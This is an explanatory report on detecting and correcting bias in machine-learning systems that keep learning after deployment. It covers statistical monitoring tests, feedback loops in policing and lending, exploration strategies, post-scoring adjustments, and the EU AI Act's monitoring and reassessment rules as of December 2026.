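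With approval rates of 20% and 16%, a bettor who knew the best bet from the start would need about 1,100 pairs to reach 20. With rates of 20% and 10%, the same bettor would need only about 150. Pairing leaves most majority decisions unused, because nine arrive for every minority one. Chugg and colleagues also allow batches, and comparing each minority decision with the average of nine majority decisions reduces the requirement in the first case to about 630 minority decisions. That is similar to the 750 for the one-off test, though a real bettor would take longer because it has to learn the best bet.

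The basic test will eventually detect any lasting gap, even one too small to matter. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the auditor can run two tests at once, one for each direction, replacing *g* with *g* − ε in one and with −*g* − ε in the other. The bets in both tests must not be negative. The alarm then goes off if either test's wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a standard test on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating the standard test on each new batch without correction sometimes detected bias faster than betting, but only with a false-alarm rate of around half or more. With a correction for repetition, the standard test was usually slower than betting. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting stayed within its false-alarm limit, while even the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded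 its own.

An alarm from this test means that the system has been unfair at some point, though the current version may be fair. The test may also miss a gap that opens and soon closes.

### Estimating the size of a gap

The lender will usually also want to know how large the gap is. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors that update an estimate and its margin of error after every event. One monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores while the bank's loans are changing those scores.

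In their model, a repaid loan adds 1 point to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 1. One repayment in a group of 1,000 people therefore raises the group's average by 0.001. The monitor takes each score it observes and subtracts the total change in the average up to that point, so old and new observations all estimate the same starting average. It then averages these estimates and adds the total change to date to estimate the current average.

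For scores between 0 and *c*, the margin for one group after *t* observations is

*c* · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / *t*),

where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. To be 95% sure about the difference between two groups, the monitor uses a δ of 2.5% for each. On a scale from 0 to 10, 1,000 observations of each group give a margin of about 1.9 points either way, and 100,000 give about 0.19. The guarantee is therefore reliable but slow to become useful.

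Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on Google's simulation of a bank, where its estimates matched the true gap and each update took about 3 microseconds. The monitor doesn't require the bank's lending policy, but it does require a description of how each loan changes the scores. A lender knows this for its own scoring formula, but would find it much harder to say how refusing a loan affects an applicant's prospects.

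The 95% confidence level applies to each moment separately, so an auditor who keeps checking until an estimate looks worrying faces the repeated-testing problem again. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents some monitors with margins of this kind and others whose margins hold at all times together.

### Auditing a model that its owner keeps updating

A model's owner may replace it before an outside auditor has finished the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which replacements would leave the result valid. The owner gives the auditor a sample of decisions and says what type of model it may switch to. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates and identifies models of the new type that have the same gap. The owner can then adopt any of these without invalidating the audit.

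If the new type includes a limited number of possible models, the number of decisions required grows slowly as more models are included. By their formula, going from 1,000 possible models to a million raises the number of decisions by a little over half, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. They also proved that no sample of decisions is large enough for types of model with unlimited complexity.

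Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the US, and on student results. They replaced a simple model with a neural network or a combination of decision trees. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student results. An error of 2.3 points would be too large for the lender, whose gap is 4 points.

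The method suits planned retraining better than continuous updating, because the owner has to say in advance what may replace the model. It also preserves the gap only for the population the auditor sampled. If different people start applying, the auditor has to measure again.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If defaults take a year to appear, the error rates a lender calculates this week apply to a model it has since retrained about 50 times. They are still good evidence about the old model, and a missed third payment can give an earlier, rougher indication of default. For the current model, the lender has to rely mainly on approval rates.

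With partial feedback, a lender never sees some outcomes. Suppose it approves 120 of 200 minority applicants, of whom 108 repay. It doesn't know how many of the 80 people it refused would have repaid, so the share of good borrowers (applicants who would repay) that it approved could be anywhere from 57% (108 of 188, if all 80 would have repaid) to 100% (if none would have). If it also approves 800 of 1,000 majority applicants and 744 repay, the range for that group is 79% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the lender cannot tell which group's good borrowers it refuses more often.

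The lender can narrow the range by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. If it lends to 20 of the 80 and 10 repay, its best estimate is that it originally approved 73% of the minority's good borrowers, with a 95% range of roughly 65% to 83%.

Because badly served users may leave, a monitor should also count departures by group, not only errors among the users who remain.

### Decisions that change the outcome

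A hospital model may correctly predict that some patients have a 60% risk of a complication without treatment, and a treatment may halve that risk. If doctors treat 80% of the flagged patients in group A and 40% in group B, 36% of the flagged patients in group A and 48% in group B will have the complication. In a monitor that only compares predictions with outcomes, the model will appear to overestimate the risk, especially for group A, although its predictions are correct for both groups.

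Looking only at untreated patients gives the correct 60% in this example, but doctors usually choose whom to treat for a reason. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when untreated patients are still informative. The monitor should compare patients with the same predicted risk instead of calculating an overall error rate. One of two conditions must then hold:

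- Among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, doctors' choices are unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors' choices do distort the results, but by the same amount over time. The monitor then gets the level of risk wrong but can still detect a change in it.

The hospital must also keep the cases it uses for monitoring separate from those it uses for retraining. If doctors come to trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated patients remain and detection slows.

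Feng and colleagues tested their method on hospital records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The frozen version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate. They monitored the model's predictions for all patients together, so the test doesn't show how quickly the method would find a decline in one group. To compare groups, the second condition would have to hold for each group, and if doctors changed how they treat only one group, that could look like bias in the model.

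### Unrecorded group membership

The betting test and the Henzinger monitors assume that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. Many organisations don't record ethnicity, and some estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does for its ads.

Suppose 70% of the people labelled as minority really belong to the minority, and 95% of those labelled as majority really belong to the majority. If true approval rates are 16% and 20%, the measured rates are

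0.70 · 16% + 0.30 · 20% = 17.2% and 0.95 · 20% + 0.05 · 16% = 19.8%.

The measured gap is 2.6 points instead of 4. By the same formula as before, the lender needs about 23,500 decisions in total to detect it, compared with 7,500 if it knew everyone's group. If the lender knows how often the labels are wrong, it can recover the true gap by dividing 2.6 by 0.65 (0.70 + 0.95 − 1).

This correction assumes that mislabelled people are treated like the rest of their true group, which may be false. Minority applicants with majority-sounding names and addresses may get loans more easily than other minority applicants. If the lender approves 20% of them but only 12.5% of the minority applicants it labels correctly, the true gap is still about 4 points, but the measured gap is 5.25. Estimated labels can therefore make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

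A gap between the labelled groups is still reliable evidence that people with certain names and addresses fare worse. To find out what the gap shows about the actual groups, the lender could ask a sample of applicants their ethnicity, where the law allows, and compare the answers with its labels.

### Small and overlapping groups

A system can be biased against people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women from one minority, without obvious bias by age, sex or ethnicity alone. Each added characteristic divides the data into smaller groups, which makes bias harder to detect. In the simulated hospital data of Roy and colleagues, the smallest group defined by sex had about 149 patients with the disease in question, and the smallest detectable gap in error rates was 15 percentage points. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three such patients,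 and the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, which is impossible because error rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

Tests by age found no significant difference for any of the 16 diseases, but for the smallest age group they could detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap with every result. Ferrara defines a "no-power zone" where a group is too small for the test to find bias, and uses Bayesian statistics for small groups and a standard test for large ones.

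Very small groups can also produce misleadingly large gaps. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 100 percentage points with all groups included, and 30 points without groups of fewer than 30 people. Leaving out the smallest groups makes the measurement more stable, but then nobody is monitoring how the system treats their members. To monitor these groups, an organisation can combine several months of data if the model has changed little, or have people review individual cases, though neither method will reveal a moderate gap quickly.

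The affected group may also be one that nobody thought to list. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes tests that can detect when performance declines for part of the population, even if the average is stable. According to the paper, identifying the affected group and detecting gradual declines are open problems.

### What current tools do

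According to Narla, the widely used fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn measure a model at a single point in time. A lender can rerun them every month, but it has to add its own rule for combining the results. Narla also notes that a well-known 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems contains seven monitoring tests, none of which covers fairness.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify monitors live systems by recalculating measures of bias for each scheduled time window. It sends an alert if the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) for a measure falls outside an allowed range. Because it checks each window separately, bias too small to detect in any one window can continue indefinitely without an alert.

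## How can the bias be corrected while the system keeps running?

An organisation that finds bias in a running system can respond in several ways, some of which interfere with learning much more than others. The most drastic is to stop the learning or return to an earlier version. The organisation can also test each update before release, restrict what the system may learn from, or change the learning rule. The mildest option is to leave the model alone and adjust the decisions made from its scores. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no fairness intervention helps everywhere, and that the right one depends on the system's feedback loop.

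### Stopping, testing and restricting

Returning to an earlier version is quick, as OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update showed, but the organisation must have kept a fair version. The data from the biased period also remain, so retraining may reproduce the bias unless somebody removes or reweights them. Stopping the learning leaves existing bias in place, so a lender's model that wrongly refuses applicants from one group will continue to refuse them.

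Testing each update before release lets the system keep learning while keeping worse versions from the public. The test works best when the current and new versions judge the same cases. Suppose a lender runs both models on 750 past applications from minority applicants. The new model refuses 30 applicants the current one approved and approves 10 it refused, so the approval rate falls by 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 points. If each model had judged a different set of 750 applicants, the margin would have been about 3.9 points, too wide to distinguish the fall from chance.

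*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), a study of such paired comparisons, treats an inconclusive test as a separate result from finding that the gap grew, shrank or stayed within a set margin. A lender should not count an inconclusive test as a pass. Besides comparing each update with the current version, the lender needs a fixed limit on the gap, because ten updates that each widen it by half a point add up to 5 points.

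Restricting the data a system learns from can remove a feedback loop at its source. A police force can leave drug arrests out of its software's records, and a tutoring website can learn from ratings after lessons instead of clicks on profiles. Such restrictions are easy to explain and check, but the remaining data can contain proxies for what was excluded, and the ratings may reflect prejudice too.

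### Discounting crimes in heavily patrolled places

Ensign and colleagues proposed changing the learning rule for predictive policing so that it discards a larger share of the incidents patrols discover in districts they visit more often. If two districts have equal crime but one gets 90% of patrols, about 90% of the crimes that patrols discover will come from there. The new rule therefore discards 90% of the incidents that patrols discover in that district and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ.

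| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the day's patrol goes there | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a patrol finds a crime | 10% | 10% |
| Daily chance of a new record, uncorrected | 9% | 1% |
| Share of discoveries kept | 10% | 90% |
| Daily chance of a new record, corrected | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Both records now grow equally fast, so the split moves towards 50/50. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the records grow in the ratio 10 to 11. District B then ends up with the correct 52.4% of patrols instead of all of them.

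The repair can be slow because the old records stay in the urn. If the districts start with 90 and 10 records, district A's average share takes about 20 years of daily patrols to fall to 60%. A force can speed this up by dropping old records. It can also keep every incident but divide its weight by the chance that its district was patrolled, so that an incident discovered in district A counts as 1.1 and one in district B as 10. The same fall then takes about four years, but the estimates vary more because a single incident can count as ten.

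Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol by filtering the incidents it received, without changing the algorithm. Crimes that residents report do not need this filtering. In year-long simulations, the busier Oakland area's share of patrols fluctuated around the correct 56.7%, although the results were still noisy.

The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate everywhere. If officers stop people more readily in one district, the corrected system will learn that difference as a difference in crime. The correction also needs some patrols in every district. If a rule always sends the patrol to the district with more records, the chance of a patrol elsewhere is zero, so the force would discard every discovery and learn nothing.

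### Deliberate exploration

Exploration means deciding some cases against the current estimate to test whether the estimate is right. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why a lender may need it. If the lender's cut-off starts too strict, and retraining never leads it to approve anyone it would previously have refused, it can never reach the best policy.

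One simulation used US credit score data to model a lender that needed 70% of its loans repaid. When the lender had repayment records only for people above a cut-off score of 650 or higher, models trained on those records were essentially useless, however many records there were. The strictest cut-offs still led to equal approval rates for Black and white applicants, so a monitor that tracked only the difference in approval rates would not have detected the problem.

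The random loans used for monitoring also solve this problem, as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of getting one. A fixed rule, such as approving every fiftieth application, works too. The lender can still approve everyone it expects to repay. When it retrains the system, it divides each case's weight by that case's chance of approval, as in the policing correction.

Exploration is expensive mainly when the original refusals were justified. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit from a repaid loan, loses 9 on a default, and makes 20 exploratory loans to a group it had been refusing. If only half the borrowers repay, the lender loses 80 units, and ten people have a default on their records. If 19 repay, it earns 10 units and discovers that it had been turning away good customers.

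Other lenders may benefit without sharing the cost. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, somebody who can see others' results can keep their own total loss from learning below a fixed limit, however long the learning lasts. A bank with access to its rivals' repayment records could similarly let them take the risk. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) treats dividing the burden between groups as a bargaining problem. In policing and bail, much of the burden would fall on people who never agreed to it, such as residents of a district that gets extra patrols or victims of a defendant released as an experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by coin flip unethical.

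Evidence from hiring is more encouraging. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested two models on past applications for professional jobs at a large US company. Both learned from the results of the interviews they recommended. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants whose chances were harder to predict, so someone with an unusual background could outrank an applicant with a slightly higher predicted chance.

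| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was 5 points lower than the other model's, but still much higher than the recruiters'. The models' rates are estimates, because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Hiring also depends on the company's own judgement, which may be biased, and few applicants had job performance records to compare it with.

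Li and colleagues then removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model's inputs. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, the white share fell from 33% to 23%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The model no longer had the information that Asian applicants belonged to a large, familiar group, so it gave them larger exploration bonuses. Withholding protected characteristics can therefore weaken a correction and unintentionally shift places between groups.

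### The price of being fair while learning

An uncertainty bonus helps groups with little data, but it can favour a worse applicant over a better one. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a standard that forbids this. The learner may give one option a higher chance of being chosen than another only if the first is truly better. It must have a high probability, for example 95%, of following this rule in every round.

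In the simplest case, a lender sorts applicants into *k* groups and knows nothing else about them. It must give two groups equal chances of a loan until the confidence intervals for their repayment rates no longer overlap. Suppose the intervals are 70–90% for group A, 60–75% for group B and 50–65% for group C. A's interval is entirely above C's, but the lender still can't favour A over C, because B's interval overlaps with both and B must therefore have the same chance as each of them.

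Joseph and colleagues proved that this caution can slow learning. With *k* groups, an ordinary learner starts to do reasonably well after a number of rounds proportional to *k*, but a fair one needs a number proportional to *k*³ in the worst case. For ten groups, those numbers are 10 and 1,000, each multiplied by some constant. In the difficult cases, neighbouring groups differ by only about 1/(3*k*), so telling them apart takes about *k*² observations of each group, or about *k*³ in total.

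When the learner also has information about individuals, the number of rounds it needs depends on how that information relates to repayment. The number stays manageable if repayment follows a weighted sum of an applicant's features. If repayment instead depends on an unknown checklist, such as having a degree and no previous default, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

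These are worst cases, and a lender comparing two or three groups may lose little. But the exploring model in the hiring study does not meet this standard, so an employer has to choose between giving an advantage to applicants whose ability is uncertain and never favouring a weaker applicant. Both policies could reasonably be described as fair.

### Adjusting decisions after scoring

Many organisations can't change a model's learning rule because they bought the model. They can still adjust how they use its scores, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Meta's Variance Reduction System similarly changes the bids and leaves the click predictions unchanged.

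Narla tested group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, health, education and lending. In each evaluation, a standard tool chose cut-offs for up to three models to equalise selection rates between groups, giving 21 cases.

| Gap in selection rates beforehand | Cases | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
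| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured them. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data raised the successes from 9 to 13 of 14. The remaining failure reversed when the tool chose its cut-offs on data the model had not trained on. Five of the 14 cases used the same law school records, so they aren't independent.

Narla concludes that an organisation should check the size of a gap before correcting it, because correcting a near-fair model can create bias. The advice is sensible, but the evidence of harm is weak. Of the three small gaps that grew after correction, two were in farm loans compared by type of business, and the third grew by only a tenth of a point.

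The consumer loan results are more worrying. One model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in all four groups, up from under 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Auditors who checked only the ratio would have judged the correction a success. Some of the increase may have come from the tool's different definition of accuracy, because Narla did not separate its effect from that of the fairness correction.

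*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) made a broader comparison, testing 17 methods on eight tasks, and its results were no more encouraging. The methods improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios and reduced both fairness and the model's performance in 25%.

### Corrections that move the gap or overshoot

Correcting bias on one characteristic can increase it on another. Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare model because the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. According to Lighthouse Reports, this removed most of that gap but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found similar side effects with standard methods, especially when the characteristic being corrected for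 was not positively correlated with the others.

The gap may also move to a later stage. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) simulated a social network that gave two groups equal exposure in its connection suggestions. The minority's networks still fell behind, probably because people with larger networks were also more likely to have their invitations accepted, an advantage that equal exposure did not remove.

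When a system sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, a correction can hide a gap instead of closing it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality among all applicants. A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors distort the measurement. If it refuses 40% of a group and underestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 20 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group will be 8 points too low. The paper's method limits this error and encourages exploration. In partly simulated tests, its results came close to those of a system that could see every outcome.

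A correction can overshoot when outcome data arrive late. Suppose a lender's error rates differ by 8 points between two groups, and each month it adjusts its cut-offs to remove half the gap in its latest figures. With up-to-date figures, the gap would fall to 4 points, then 2, then 1. If the figures are three months old, the gap closes after two months, but the figures still show 8 points, so the lender keeps correcting. After five months, the gap is 10 points in the other direction. Removing only a tenth of the measured gap each month would avoid the overshoot, but about 2 points would remain after nine months.

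*Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (2019) left such delays to future research. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) has since found that they made little difference in simulations of a system that chose among several models. When the system's only aim was fairness, delays did not make the paper's main method less fair, even when outcomes took an average of 10,000 rounds to arrive. This is probably because the system chose between existing models, whereas the lender adds each new adjustment to the last. The lender would be less likely to overshoot if it kept track of corrections whose effects it can't yet see.

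### Would a frozen system be safer?

Constant correction makes a system harder to test, because audits go out of date. It also makes the system harder to explain, because a refused applicant may get an explanation that no longer fits the current model. Some corrections also involve chance. The tool in Narla's study made some decisions at random, and gave different results in otherwise identical runs until Narla used the same random numbers each time. With exploration, two people with the same score can get different decisions.

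But a frozen system can become unfair as conditions change. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied a property-valuation system that holds its values fixed between updates. Suppose it correctly values homes in two districts at $200,000, and prices then rise by 10% in one district only. Homes there are then valued at 91% of their market price, compared with 100% in the other district. If property tax depends on these values, owners in the district where prices stayed the same pay too much relative to those in the other. Prices alone are enough to predict the direction of this drift.

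In a partly simulated test of credit models, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that differences between racial groups varied from year to year even though the type of model stayed the same. Recalibrating the scores by group reduced the gap in selection rates by about 2.6 points on average, without reducing accuracy.

This is a good reason to update a system, but not to let it update continuously, because updates can also introduce errors. *Fairness Drift* warns that a model that prices districts at their current level will err in one direction if price trends continue and in the other if they don't. For lending, hiring and welfare, periodic releases of a fixed model are usually the better compromise, and regulators may be able to approve some kinds of change in advance. An organisation that keeps each old version, along with its correction rule and any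 random numbers it used, can rerun a disputed application and explain the decision the applicant actually received.

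## What does the law require after launch, and is it done?

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has a general law in force that requires the owner of a learning system to measure its bias while it runs. The EU has adopted a monitoring duty for systems it considers high-risk, but postponed it until the end of 2027. Existing duties cover particular places, platforms or industries.

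| Rule | What it requires after launch | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Limit feedback loops, monitor performance | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The same | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act: very large platforms | Assess risks to rights, including non-discrimination, every year | In force |
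| New York City's Local Law 144: hiring tools | Independent bias audit every year | In force |
| Colorado's insurance regulation | Test for unfair discrimination, monitor models for drift | In force |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | Notice, explanation and human review, but no bias test | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Article 15(4), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to build such a system to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The developer must also ensure that suitable measures address any remaining feedback loops.

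Article 15(4) adopts most of what the EDPS asked for in 2020. It requires developers to reduce the risk during development, which makes sense only if they can anticipate some of it. It also requires them to deal with the remaining loops, which resembles the EDPS's demand for correction in use. But the wording "as far as possible" implies that developers can't prevent every loop, which fits the narrow reading of the Commission's disputed sentence. Article 15(4) doesn't mention measuring bias either, so any duty to measure it has to come from the Act's general monitoring duty.

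Article 15 is about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops belong there because they can cause distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Article 15's wording fits less well when a system learns bias from prejudiced users without any loop, as when a hiring agent picks up a recruiter's existing preference for men. Article 10, which requires developers to examine training data for bias, would be more useful in that case.

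The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out some of the systems whose feedback loops researchers have studied most. The list includes placing targeted job ads, so it may cover Facebook's delivery of job ads, but it doesn't include housing ads. It includes some software that assesses whether a particular person will offend, but apparently not software that only predicts where crimes will happen. It usually doesn't cover video feeds or general chat assistants either.

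### When does a learned change create a new system?

Before launching a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

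Article 43(4) exempts learned changes from a new assessment if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). Without this exemption, a system that updates hourly would need a new assessment every hour. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the developer must have assessed the predetermined changes.

A developer can set limits on how a system may behave, even though it cannot list every future set of weights. Suppose the developer of a hiring tool declares that the tool will retrain every month on the same kind of data, and that the ratio of selection rates between men and women will stay above 0.9. A change from 0.96 to 0.93 would then need no new assessment, but a fall to 0.75 would be outside the declared limits, and the developer would have to reassess the tool if the fall affected its compliance.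 Under the Act, then, a new assessment is necessary partly because nobody foresaw the change, whereas the Commission suggested in 2020 that unforeseen bias might not be a design flaw.

The developer chooses the limits, which weakens the requirement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that developers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. If the hiring tool's maker had declared a limit of 0.7, the assessment would have covered the fall to 0.75. An authority could later object that such a limit was too loose. But for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the developer carries out the assessment itself, so nobody else has to approve the limit before launch.

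It is also unclear how much retraining the exemption covers. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits continuous updating better than a monthly retraining run by staff. Retraining that the developer planned and assessed should still not count as a substantial modification, but a planned update is harder to classify when it has an unplanned effect. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that periodically retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, with slight shifts in performance between demographic groups. CERRE's paper leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, but recommends that official guidance treat significant changes in bias as a sign that compliance is affected, with numerical thresholds where feasible. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

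A customer that substantially modifies a system can become legally responsible as its provider. In another version of CERRE's example, the retailer starts using the tool to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. The retailer would probably then have to do the new assessment. It is less clear whether adjusting the ranking weights or lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings counts as a substantial modification, although either could change the gap between groups without altering code or training data.

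Assessing systems separately can miss a change in how they work together. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. But the other two systems were tested with the old scores, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

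### Who has to watch the system?

The developer has the main monitoring duty. Article 72, as quoted by ai-act-law.eu, requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on feedback loops. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which should help with cases like the hospital's.

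Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, so a developer could test a slowly changing system less often than one that updates every night. It does not specify a measure of bias, a time window or a limit that should trigger an alarm, so a developer that tracks only average accuracy might believe it had complied, even while accuracy for one group declined. The duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces that use a system, although the developer may need those data to detect bias in policing.

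Deployers, the organisations that use a system on people, have a narrower duty. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and pass on relevant information. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system and, if they control the input data, ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the instructions don't tell an employer to compare men's and women's results, Article 26 probably doesn't clearly require the comparison, though discrimination law gives the employer a good reason to make it.

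Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. At 100 decisions a day, six months of logs cover about 18,000 decisions. That is enough to detect the four-point gap in selection rates from the earlier example, where the lender needed 7,500. The logs are less useful for measuring error rates, because an employer may need a year to find out whether the people it hired do well. By then, it could have deleted the logs that show how the system scored them.

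### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, allows more organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, so an organisation may be unable to check for ethnic bias because it isn't allowed to know people's ethnicity. The original AI Act made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

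The extension is particularly relevant to feedback loops because it covers biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the permission was extended because deployers' actions and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause bias. Organisations can already rely on this permission without waiting for the high-risk duties to apply. But the new permission for deployers and for other kinds of AI does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

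An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the data, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions cause problems for a system that keeps learning. Bias can return after a correction, so a monitor needs group labels for as long as the system runs, but the deletion rule seems designed for a correction that ends. The developer has the main duty to monitor, but the employer or bank usually has the data and cannot pass on individuals' ethnicity under Article 4a. It could probably send totals instead, such as 12 of 60 minority applicants shortlisted and 110 of 440 others. The developer could then calculate the ratio of the two shortlisting rates, here 0.8, without receiving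 individual records, and combine totals from many customers.

The Omnibus also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. Developers still need a plan in their technical documentation, but the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template that lists what the plan must include. Instead, it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The change gives developers more freedom to fit monitoring to their systems, but makes it harder to show that a plan without any comparison between groups is inadequate.

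The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Omnibus's recitals attribute the compliance problems partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The provisions on reassessment and monitoring are not in the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies.

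The Act will cover most high-risk systems launched before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could change its behaviour every week, and its owner could argue that the Act doesn't apply because learning was always part of the design. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but an older tool has no initial conformity assessment to show which changes its developer foresaw. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

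The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to assess every year whether their services, including recommendation and advertising systems, threaten fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and to take reasonable measures against the risks they find. Platforms must also repeat the assessment before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and pay for an independent audit each year. These duties cover feeds that the AI Act leaves out, but platforms can choose how to measure discrimination.

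### The draft standard on bias

Technical standards will supply some of the detail missing from the AI Act. Using them is voluntary, but a developer that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, lists an English draft from November 2026.

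According to Napolitano, the draft opened for public comment in October and requires developers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They must record all this in a "bias profile". Developers bear the burden of proof, because their tests must show that a system is acceptable.

Setting tolerances in advance would prevent a developer from choosing whichever measure makes its system look fair. However, the draft requires tests only of the data and the system's outputs, and recommends testing real-world outcomes. An output test can show that a lender approves fewer minority applicants, but not whether it is refusing people who would have repaid.

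Public comments on prEN 18283 may not change its first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations responsible for the draft, adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This would save time, but if they use it for prEN 18283, a weak provision on outcomes could remain until the next edition. *Standardised bias?* also questions whether standards bodies can feasibly and legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights.

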